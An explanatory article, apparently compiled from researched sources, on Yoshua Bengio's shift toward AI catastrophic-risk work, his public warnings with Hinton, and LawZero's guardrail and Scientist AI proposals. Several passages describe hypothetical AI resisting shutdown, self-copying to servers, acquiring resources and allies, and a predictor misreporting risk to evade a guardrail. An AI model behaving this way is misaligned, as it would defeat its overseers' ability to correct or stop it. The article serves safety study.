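# Yoshua Bengio's influence on AI safety and Mila's turn toward safety research

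## Bengio and Mila before his change of mind, up to early 2023

Yoshua Bengio (born 1964) is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, the branch of AI in which large artificial neural networks learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. For most of his career he tried to make such networks more capable. In 2023 he concluded that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and he has worked on that risk since.

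Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. ACM ByteCast, a podcast of the society that gives the award, introduced him as the most cited computer scientist. In 2026 Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, introduced him as the most cited living scientist in any field. Some of those citations are for his group's work on attention, a technique that lets a network weigh which parts of its input matter at each step. That work led to the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

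These credentials later mattered because nobody could dismiss Bengio as belonging to an older school of AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the main AI textbook, had been warning in public since 2013 that people might lose control of very capable AI. Deep learning was then overtaking every older approach. David Krueger, a student of Bengio's at the time, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* (2026) that researchers around him in Montreal wrote Russell off as a man of "good old-fashioned AI", meaning the methods that came before machine learning.

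Mila, the Quebec AI institute, began as the laboratory Bengio founded at the Université de Montréal in 1993. In 2017 it became a partnership with McGill University and two other Montreal schools, and by 2022 it had about 1,000 students and researchers and 100 faculty members. Most of them worked on deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Others applied these methods to subjects such as climate change. In a 2017 grant page titled *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, the funder Open Philanthropy ranked Mila among the very top academic deep learning labs and noted that many of the field's most talented researchers spent time in Bengio's group before moving to other universities or to industry.

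Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, with human extinction as the extreme case. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio also counts outcomes that severely damage human rights and democracy. An agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions, rather than only answering questions. Misalignment is a gap between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Bengio compares the difficulty of avoiding it to that of writing laws that capture what society wants from corporations, which keep finding loopholes. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. It would usually result from a capable, misaligned agent. But a catastrophe could also happen without misalignment, if somebody deliberately gave a powerful system a destructive goal.

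### What he believed before 2023

Bengio gave the fullest account of his earlier views in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023). He wrote that he began his career in 1986 purely in search of the principles of intelligence, which he suspected were few and simple, like the laws of physics. For most of his career, he gave no thought to harmful uses of his results, because the systems in the lab were so far below human ability and the work was academic.

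When industry took up deep learning in the 2010s, Bengio began to think about AI's effects on society, mostly the good ones: drug discovery, biomedical science and the fight against climate change. He worried about harms that were already visible or close at hand. He wanted rules against discrimination by biased systems and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and he objected that the expertise, money and power behind AI were concentrated in a small, unrepresentative group of people. Conversations with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI (2017-2018), a statement of ethical principles. From 2020 to 2022 he led the working group on responsible AI of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.

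Bengio left catastrophic risk out of this programme. He thought human-level AI was plausible but decades to centuries away, and that society would benefit greatly well before then. He also thought that anything so distant would probably look quite different from current methods, so nobody could yet design safety mechanisms for it. He was glad that some people studied AI safety and was content to continue his own work on giving neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

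Nearly all of this depends on the first premise. If human-level AI is close, the benefits may not come first, and current methods become a reasonable guide to the systems that need to be made safe. The premise also supports less than he then used it to support. Krueger objected to colleagues calling the problem too distant because solving it might take major research breakthroughs or a highly coordinated international response, and those can take decades too.

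Bengio evaluated Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) before publication. He accepted its argument about misalignment intellectually, and became more aware that humanity might not survive losing control of superhuman systems. But he still believed that AI research was on a good course overall, and he did not change what he worked on.

### Arguments inside Mila

Bengio has said that by the time he read Russell's book, he had been exposed to the idea of loss of control for years, including by one of his own students.

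Krueger entered the field because of extinction risk. In late 2012 he watched Hinton's online lectures on neural networks, saw that deep learning worked, and cut his guess for human-level AI from a century to a couple of decades. He began a master's degree in Montreal in 2013 and, according to Mila's *David Scott Krueger*, did his graduate studies under Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville. (He later returned to Mila as a professor.) He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that nobody was really thinking about the risk. He testified that the subject was close to taboo and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers.

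The best first-hand record of the disagreement is the first part of *Diary of a Doomer*. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that machines much smarter than people might wipe out humanity. The book drew wide press coverage, and Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play the concerns down. He then posted the broadcast to his group's mailing list, along with an article critical of an open letter on AI from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. He thought the research agenda behind the letter was too mild, and that the field needed to refocus on these problems instead of adding a little more work on them. He also thought political change mattered even more than research, because competing companies and countries would choose the immediate payoff of powerful AI over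 long-term safety.

One passage he quoted from that agenda describes the technical worry. A system that picks whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it from completing the task, including being switched off, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive. Krueger conceded that nobody had proven this would happen by default, and added that building a goal-directed system without the tendency was an open problem.

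The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 of them Krueger's and 11 Bengio's. Krueger remembers Bengio saying at the time that people who were worried "read too much science fiction", and arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. The whale example counts against the idea that size alone produces intelligence, but it doesn't address the argument about switching off, which concerns what a capable system would do, not how it became capable. Krueger is a partisan source, and he reproduced his own opening message but none of Bengio's replies, so Bengio's side is known only from Krueger's summary.

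According to Krueger, Bengio had softened by about 2016 and regarded extinction risk as a valid concern that a few people should probably think about, though he considered other problems more pressing. This matches what Bengio wrote in 2023 about his earlier views.

Bengio had plans for safety research by July 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million over four years for technical safety research at Mila. The grant included $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators in Montreal and $800,000 for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill. Bengio's share came to $400,000 a year, the full amount he had said he could use productively. He had presented several research directions, and the funder found "significant overlap" between his perspective on AI safety and its own, although some of its technical advisers had reservations about his plan. Under a forum post from that year,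 *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter credited Krueger with running safety meetups at Mila and helping to interest Bengio in the subject. Another wrote that Bengio had been dismissive at a conference three years earlier, called the grant a large change of mind, and attributed the change to a Future of Life Institute event. The comments are unsigned and individually deserve little weight, but they fit Krueger's chronology.

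By 2017 Bengio was willing to host safety research and accept a grant for it. The grant let his students choose their projects, and the funder valued it partly as a way to draw talented students into the field, so it is weak evidence about his own priorities. By his own account, he remained focused on making networks reason and did not yet think that his work might be part of the danger.

### From ChatGPT to a new estimate

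OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Bengio first looked for its failures. He found corner cases where it produced incoherent text, and took them as a sign that it was still far from "system 2" abilities, the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. The best systems had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected, and ChatGPT could at least appear to reason most of the time.

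GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and Bengio saw clear progress in its reasoning. The likely cause unsettled him as much as the result. He thought that probably nothing fundamental had changed in the design, and that the gain came from more computing power and from longer training or better data. Several papers, including his own, had argued that deep learning still lacked ingredients for reasoning, and he had spent more than two years on a training method that might supply them. If scale alone had closed so much of the gap, and his own group was already developing a method that might close the rest, an estimate in centuries was hard to keep.

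Bengio now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. In the FAQ he gave the same range with 95% confidence, but for superhuman intelligence, and said his earlier estimate had been 20 to 100 years. He did not derive these numbers from a model, and the difference between 90% and 95% means little. The shift from the earlier range to the new one changed his conclusions.

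The FAQ contains a small calculation that makes it easier to see why. Bengio asked readers to put probabilities on four statements, assuming no relevant change in regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, somebody will intentionally instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, somebody will instruct it in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
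- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The approximate risk is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)].

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. Bengio left readers to choose the numbers. If every probability is one half, the result is about 19%. If P(A) is 1% and the rest are unchanged, it falls below half a percent. Somebody who expects superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years must put P(A) near zero, which keeps the result low however malicious people are or however poor the defences. The other questions therefore seemed unimportant under Bengio's old view, but a horizon of 5 to 20 years made them urgent, even for someone who had not changed his mind about any of them.

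Bengio also came to accept Hinton's point that human-level AI would not stay at human level, because digital machines calculate exactly and can share what they have learned at enormous speed, while human speech carries about 39 bits per second. He also saw that a user could turn a harmless-looking language model to malicious ends by prompting it or retraining it slightly, at almost no cost. AutoGPT, a program that turned a chat model into an agent acting on the internet, showed that it took little extra work to get from a model that answers questions to one that pursues goals.

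His concern grew gradually over the winter and spring of 2023. He signed the March open letter asking for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also read more of the safety literature and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable, a point he calls critically important. On May 31 the BBC ran a headline saying he felt "lost" over his life's work. He denies saying that. He had told the BBC that the moment was emotionally challenging for somebody who had built an identity around bringing something useful to society.

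### His later judgement of his own reasoning

In his August 2023 essay, Bengio mostly attributed his old position to arguments he had believed at the time, though he admitted to "somehow looking the other way". He was harder on himself in the 2026 interview with Wiblin, who recalled that Bengio had called worries about loss of control "ridiculous" in the New York Times in 2019. Bengio thought the word had probably been aimed at the *Terminator* films, but he did not defend the attitude behind it. He said he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far in the future because he was working on making AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work, not because of money.

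On this account, Bengio needed a competing emotion, not just reasoning, to change his mind. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said this emotion was love for his children and for a grandchild who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years.

This account is retrospective, and it probably gives the evidence too small a part. Bengio already had children in 2019, when he read Russell and changed nothing. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and his shorter timeline were new in early 2023. Motive may explain why he examined his earlier, longer timeline so little, but it cannot settle whether that timeline was wrong. In the interview, Wiblin pointed out that people who dismiss the risk also explain away the opposing view psychologically, by saying that worried people have absorbed too much science fiction. Bengio had said so himself about a decade earlier. He agreed with Wiblin that the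 arguments against precaution have to be considered one by one, and said that he had sought reassurance from people who thought all would be well but had not found it.

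## Public warnings with Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 to 2025

Bengio signed his first public warning in March 2023, while his views were still changing. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. He had responded to the institute's earlier letter on AI by circulating a critical article to his group. The new letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent experts auditing compliance. It called on governments to impose a pause if the main developers did not quickly agree to one that outsiders could verify. The letter has 31,810 signatures. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, Bengio gave an unexpected acceleration as his reason for signing and added that he "probably would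 not have signed such a letter a year ago".

No leading laboratory paused. O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that Google, OpenAI and OpenAI's partner Microsoft rejected the idea. Six months later, Albergotti (2023) wrote in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI.

Geoffrey Hinton did not sign the call for a pause, partly because he still worked at Google, from which he resigned in April so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He also thought a pause was "utterly unrealistic", as he said in early May, according to Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*. If the United States stopped, he argued, China would not. He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety. According to IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*,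 he made much the same case in early 2024, arguing that there was too much money to be made by going fast and that the real task was to find out how to make these systems benevolent. He and Bengio agreed about the danger from the start but disagreed about a pause, the first remedy anybody proposed.

### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 Hinton and Bengio both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton's name is listed first and Bengio's second. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. David Krueger, Bengio's former student, had helped push for the statement. He told O'Brien that people used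 to mock him for worrying about extinction from AI.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, kept the text short so that people who disagreed about which dangers were most likely and which remedies were best could all sign. As a result, it did not commit them to any action. Eight days later the British government announced the first international summit on AI safety. The statement may have contributed to that decision, but it probably wasn't the main cause, because Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the heads of the same three laboratories on 24 May, before it came out.

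Stuart Russell, Nick Bostrom and Krueger had all made the argument years earlier, but none of them had Hinton and Bengio's standing in deep learning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) relied heavily on that standing. It pointed to their Turing Awards and citation counts, and listed those who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning among the other names.

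Credentials like these make the warnings harder to ignore, but they are weak evidence of how large the risk is, because Yann LeCun shared the same award for the same work and thinks the risk is negligible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes a second-hand list of personal estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe: 20% for Bengio, 10-20% for Hinton and less than 0.01% for LeCun. The people on the list do not all mean the same thing by catastrophe, but different definitions can hardly explain a gap of at least a thousandfold.

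### From warnings to proposals

On 25 July 2023, Bengio testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, with Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He named four factors that governments could act on: who has access to powerful AI systems, how well the systems are aligned, how much raw intellectual power they have, and how much they can do in the world. He asked for national and international regulation, and for research on safety and on defences against AI systems that escape control. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a general law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

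Other advocates cited Bengio's most alarming warnings. *Taking control*, a 2023 policy paper that proposes moving frontier development into a secure international facility, quotes his warning that people could lose control in "as little as a few years" without precautions. The quotation appears under a heading about extinction risks occurring very soon. At the time, Bengio estimated that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

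The fullest joint statement of the case is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a short paper with 25 authors that appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and in *Science* in May 2024. It describes two ways people might lose control of AI. Training rewards only partly capture what developers intend, and a system left misaligned could gain trust, money and allies or copy itself to other servers, since these help with almost any goal. People could also lose control without any plotting by AI. As AI becomes cheaper and faster than human workers, companies and armies that keep people checking its decisions lose out to those that don't, so people hand over their influence to it.

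They estimated that only 1-3% of AI publications were about safety, and asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The shortfall can't be calculated from these two figures because the first is a share of papers and the second a share of spending. The request resembles Hinton's call the previous May for "comparable resources", but specifies a share.

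For governments, they recommended requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. This is a sensible answer to disagreement about timelines, since a sceptic who expects slow progress should also expect the rules to impose little burden. They wanted developers to have to make a structured case that a system is safe, as aircraft makers do. Until such rules existed, they said, companies should commit in advance to specific measures if their models showed specific dangerous abilities. Sixteen companies made commitments of roughly this kind at a summit in Seoul the day after *Science* published the paper. The idea predates the paper, as Anthropic had adopted such a policy in September 2023, a month before the preprint.

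California's bill SB 1047 was the first real chance to turn some of this into law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and submit to outside audits. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. In August 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote in support of the bill, calling it a bare minimum. LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

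Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He was disagreeing with one of the *Science* paper's main premises. Bengio and his co-authors wanted the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems because those would have the most hazardous and least predictable abilities. They wanted that scrutiny to begin during development, before the systems were used in any setting.

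In the same month, Western and Chinese scientists who had met in Venice called for international safety measures in a non-binding statement. Bengio signed it, as did Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, another Turing laureate, and Hinton took part remotely. The scientists asked countries to agree on how to respond to AI emergencies, to make developers show that their systems stay within agreed limits, and to fund independent research on verifying such claims.

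In October 2025, Bengio and Hinton went much further by signing a Future of Life Institute statement on superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people have signed.

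Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes signatories who wanted different things. The actor Stephen Fry saw no need for superintelligence at all. Bengio spoke of what science must work out in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which makes the ban conditional. Hardin also reports an American poll in which 64% opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed on the basis of the second figure that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That claim is too strong, because someone can decline to support unregulated development without opposing a race.

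Signing was a change for Hinton, who had said twenty months earlier that slowing down was neither feasible nor the main point. Bengio was continuing what he had begun with the pause letter.

Otherwise, the two men divided the work fairly consistently. Hinton gave interviews, in which he said he was not sure there was a solution. His most specific demand was that companies should not release large models openly, which he compared to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack. Bengio pressed governments on details. In 2023 he called the progress of Canada's AI bill sluggish and asked for immediate rules against bots that pass as people, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio warn “risk of extinction from AI”*. He was also doing technical research on safety, and from November 2023 he chaired the international review of the evidence. Hinton probably did more to publicize the danger,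 and Bengio far more to turn warnings into something officials could use.

### Whether researchers changed their minds

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led four rounds of nearly the same survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT, GPT-4, Hinton's resignation, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came between the 2022 round and the one in autumn 2023. The 2022 round had 738 respondents, all authors at two leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which widened the pool to six conferences and journals and had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted. Respondents were randomly given different versions of the questions, so each version had a smaller sample.

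| Chance given to | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect of human-level AI, such as extinction | median 5%, mean 14% (559 people) | median 5%, mean 9% (2,704 people) |

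None of the medians changed, and the clearest change in a mean was a decrease. The 2022 samples for the first two questions were small. With 149 widely scattered answers, the change in the first mean is uncertain by about four percentage points either way, so a modest rise could have gone unnoticed, but not a large one.

The same researchers did change their minds about timing. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 forecast. In the six years before 2022, the date had moved by one year. A shorter timeline had convinced Bengio that the danger was urgent, but his colleagues, on average, expected these machines sooner without changing their estimate of the danger.

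People may write 5% just to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", in which case the median could stay the same while attitudes changed. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the experimenters asked.

There is also a dispute about whether the survey's respondents are representative. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, refused to take part because of how the questions framed the subject. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and that people who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. The last point is the strongest,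 since a greater willingness to respond among worried people cannot explain it.

In October 2025, Grace was still describing the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon". The newest large survey is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from a group at University College London, which analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. When asked to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, 3% of researchers chose existential risk, 4% alignment and control, 9% misinformation and 11% malicious use. This shows that Bengio's priorities were unusual in his field a year after the extinction statement. It doesn't show that concern fell after 2023, because somebody can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

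In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts about the reasons for their views. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about. Bengio believed something close to the latter until 2022. The least concerned experts also knew the least about safety research. This might be because reading the arguments makes people more concerned, or because people who are already concerned are more likely to read them. The sample is small, and Field recruited most of its safety researchers through a single fellowship.

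Researchers did become more willing to speak publicly. The Center for AI Safety said it published the one-sentence statement because people found it hard to voice such concerns, and a public list would show each of them how many others shared them. Hendrycks told O'Brien that many researchers had been quietly discussing the concerns among themselves. Hendrycks and Krueger were both promoting the statement, so they are not neutral witnesses, but the 2022 survey supports them. Half of the researchers who answered it gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 5% chance, months before ChatGPT and at a time when Bengio himself still thought the problem remote. Hinton and Bengio seem to have made it respectable for their colleagues to admit a worry they already had.

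### TIME's two lists

In April 2024 TIME put Bengio on the TIME100, its annual list of the world's most influential people. Bengio took this as proof that his efforts were working, but it is weak proof, because magazine editors choose the list and the profile, TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* (2024), is by Hinton, who shared a prize with him and had signed the extinction statement with him. Hinton names governments and UN officials whom Bengio had advised or met, but no decision that any of them changed as a result. Bengio's inclusion does show that the editors considered him prominent and associated him with the risks of AI, which they probably would not have done two years earlier.

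In September TIME included him in a second list, the TIME100 AI, this time with an interview. The second entry is more useful because the interviewer raised objections. Pillay (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio*, asked whether it was unethical to make the most advanced models more capable. Bengio called the question tricky. He said an AI system has to be very good at understanding people and foreseeing consequences before it can be safe, so work on capabilities is acceptable if work on safety keeps pace. He did not think safety work was keeping pace at the leading companies.

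### The objections

Bengio and Tegmark argued at the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023 that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that it does not.

LeCun argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did jet engines. The explanation in the *Science* paper doesn't require a wish to dominate, only that a system find influence useful for whatever goal it already has. The jet engine comparison is harder to answer. It holds if failures are small enough to learn from, but Bengio is concerned about a first failure that nobody can correct. The underlying disagreement was about whether dangerous systems will arrive gradually and with warning.

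Mitchell considered the scenarios speculative and thought they drew attention from harms AI was already doing. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with Bengio's side, and afterwards 64% did. LeCun and Mitchell won under the organisers' rules because they had gained votes, but most of the audience still thought the threat was real. A three-point shift among people who bought tickets is weak evidence for either side.

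Only Mitchell's second point has lasted. Researchers in AI ethics, who study bias, labour, privacy and misinformation, have often accused those in AI safety of drawing attention away from present harms by talking about extinction. Some critics add that such talk advertises the power of the companies' products. That suspicion fits the laboratory heads who signed the 2023 statement better than Hinton, who had left Google, or Bengio, who had stayed at his university.

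Bengio told Pillay that he had campaigned on AI and human rights for much longer than on extinction, and did not see the two as opposed. He compared them to adapting to climate change and mitigating it, saying the world needs both the shorter-term and the longer-term work. The comparison doesn't fully answer the complaint, since adaptation and mitigation compete for money. His answer was stronger when Pillay asked whether governments have room for only one concern. He pointed to the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, both of which cover present harms as well as extreme ones. He also argued that avoiding catastrophe depends on preserving democracy, because a dictator surrounded by yes-men will not hear what could go wrong.

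The act and the order are good evidence that governments can attend to both, but they don't show how much more the ethics researchers might have won if extinction had stayed out of the headlines. It is also fair to complain that so much of the coverage went to a worry that 3% of researchers put first.

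## Safety research at Mila and LawZero, 2023 to 2026

While Bengio was signing statements and advising governments, he also shifted his own research to the question of how to build a capable AI system that has no goals of its own.

Mila changed more slowly. In November 2024 David Krueger, who had argued with Bengio about extinction as a student there, returned as a professor. The same month, the Canadian government chose Mila as the venue for launching its AI Safety Institute. Because the institute is a federal body, with C$50 million over five years, the choice shows Mila's standing with the government more than any change in its research. Bengio also co-leads the "AI Safety and Alignment" group at IVADO, a Montreal research consortium.

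In March 2025 Bengio stepped down as Mila's scientific director and became an adviser. In June he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Its name comes from Isaac Asimov's "zeroth law", which forbids a robot to harm humanity. Mila incubated LawZero, which started with about $30 million in donations and more than a dozen researchers. Hugo Larochelle, a former doctoral student of Bengio's who had led Google's AI research in Montreal, became Mila's scientific director in September 2025. He was known for his work on deep learning rather than on catastrophic risk.

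### An upper limit on the chance of harm

Nobody can test a powerful agent in every situation it might meet. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed a separate guardrail that estimates the risk of each action just before the agent takes it and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The risk is hard to estimate because it depends on how the world works, and several theories may fit the data.

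A Bayesian system gives each theory a prior probability and then, as data arrive, a posterior probability that reflects how well the theory predicted them. The obvious estimate of risk is the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by their posteriors. But that average is too low if the true theory predicts serious harm and has little weight so far. Bengio and colleagues wanted a figure that the true risk would probably not exceed. They let the user choose δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds at all times and for every action:

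true chance of harm ≤ largest value of (posterior × predicted harm) ÷ (δ × prior of the true theory)

The formula takes the largest entry across all the theories. The proof uses the fact that the data come from the true theory. On average, the reciprocal of that theory's posterior never rises, so it has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value. If δ is 0.1, the true theory's posterior therefore has at least a 90% chance of never falling below a tenth of its prior. As long as the posterior stays above that level, the true theory's entry is at least as large as the true risk, so the largest entry is too.

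Suppose three theories remain, δ is 0.1 and the true theory's prior was 0.2.

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.000095 |
| Medium-risk | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| High-risk | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The largest product is 0.005. Dividing it by 0.1 × 0.2 gives a bound of 0.25. The average predicted harm, which is the sum of the last column, is about 0.0055. A guardrail that blocks anything riskier than 1% would allow the action if it used the average and block it if it used the bound.

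The bound is far too cautious if the low-risk or medium-risk theory is true, because the real risk is then at most 1% and the bound overstates it at least 25 times. If the high-risk theory is true, its posterior has dropped from 0.2 to 0.01, below the floor of 0.02. This is one of the unlucky cases the guarantee doesn't cover, and the real risk of 50% is twice the bound. The bound also depends on the prior of the true theory, which nobody knows. If that prior were 0.05 instead of 0.2, as it would be if spread evenly over twenty theories, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing. A realistic system would have to spread its prior over far more theories than that.

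Bengio and colleagues therefore prefer a stronger version. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and the theories ranked above it. The bound is the largest harm that any remaining theory predicts. The guarantee requires α to be smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, a product that equals 0.02 in the example. Setting α to 0.019 drops the high-risk theory and gives a bound of 1%, while setting it to 0.005 keeps that theory and gives a bound of 50%. Both values satisfy the theorem, so the bound depends heavily on the designer's choice of α.

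Both versions assume that the true theory is on the system's list with a prior above zero, that the system can calculate posteriors exactly, and that somebody has defined harm as an event that either happens or doesn't. A neural network would only approximate the posteriors, and an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list these as open problems, along with the difficulty of finding the most cautious plausible theory quickly enough to use it.

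In their experiment, an agent played a gambling game, choosing among ten slot machines for up to 25 rounds. The rewards depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits, one of 1,024 possibilities. A reward above a set threshold caused an explosion and ended the game, so the most profitable choices were also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting. They compared the stronger bound, a similar bound that assumes independent observations, the plain average, and a guardrail that was given the true theory.

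With α near zero, the stronger bound rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α near one, the bound rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game results therefore give little reason to prefer the bound, whose advantage is its guarantee. Even the cheating guardrail often failed when it allowed a 10% risk per round, because taking that risk 25 times in a row gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

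### A predictor with nothing to gain

Any guardrail of this kind needs an honest predictor, since a predictor with its own goals could report a low risk to let a dangerous action through. In February 2025, Bengio and his colleagues proposed a solution called Scientist AI, a system that estimates what is true and predicts consequences without preferring any of them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for its safety.

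They trace unintended goals to two common training methods. A language model first learns to imitate text written by people, whose goals include staying alive. Developers then reward it for answers that evaluators like, which teaches it to influence evaluators.

To keep the system from imitating people, Bengio and colleagues would have it store direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as claims that somebody made. For example, a Flat Earth Society FAQ states that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, and the system would record only that the society said so in 2025. During training, a component called the Explainer proposes reasons why somebody made a claim, which must always include the possibility that the claim is true. The main component, the Predictor, learns to assign probabilities to these reasons. A user could then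 ask how likely a claim is to be true, instead of what a person would probably say about it.

So that the system doesn't learn to influence people, training may use only a fixed set of data, and the Predictor gets a perfect score only if its answers match the Bayesian posterior. No part of training may reward or select a Predictor based on what happens, or might happen, when people receive its answers. Developers couldn't choose between two versions by checking whose forecasts came true after release. A forecast of a bank run can cause one, so that choice would favour systems that make their own predictions come true. Developers could still add the outcomes to the data for a later training run. Companies would find the rule hard to follow because they normally keep whichever version users prefer.

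The Predictor answers every query, but a surrounding program can withhold the answer. That program uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If release raises the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm) by at least a set amount, the program withholds the answer. On this scale, an increase from one in a million to two in a million counts about as much as an increase from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. The comparison works only where withholding the answer is the safe choice, which it might not be in a medical emergency.

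The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of harm over its whole deployment by more than a chosen limit, even behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C is a limit on how many times training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training,

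chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, but it assumes that a finite C exists. Whether the result is reassuring depends on the size of R and C, and nobody can calculate either directly.

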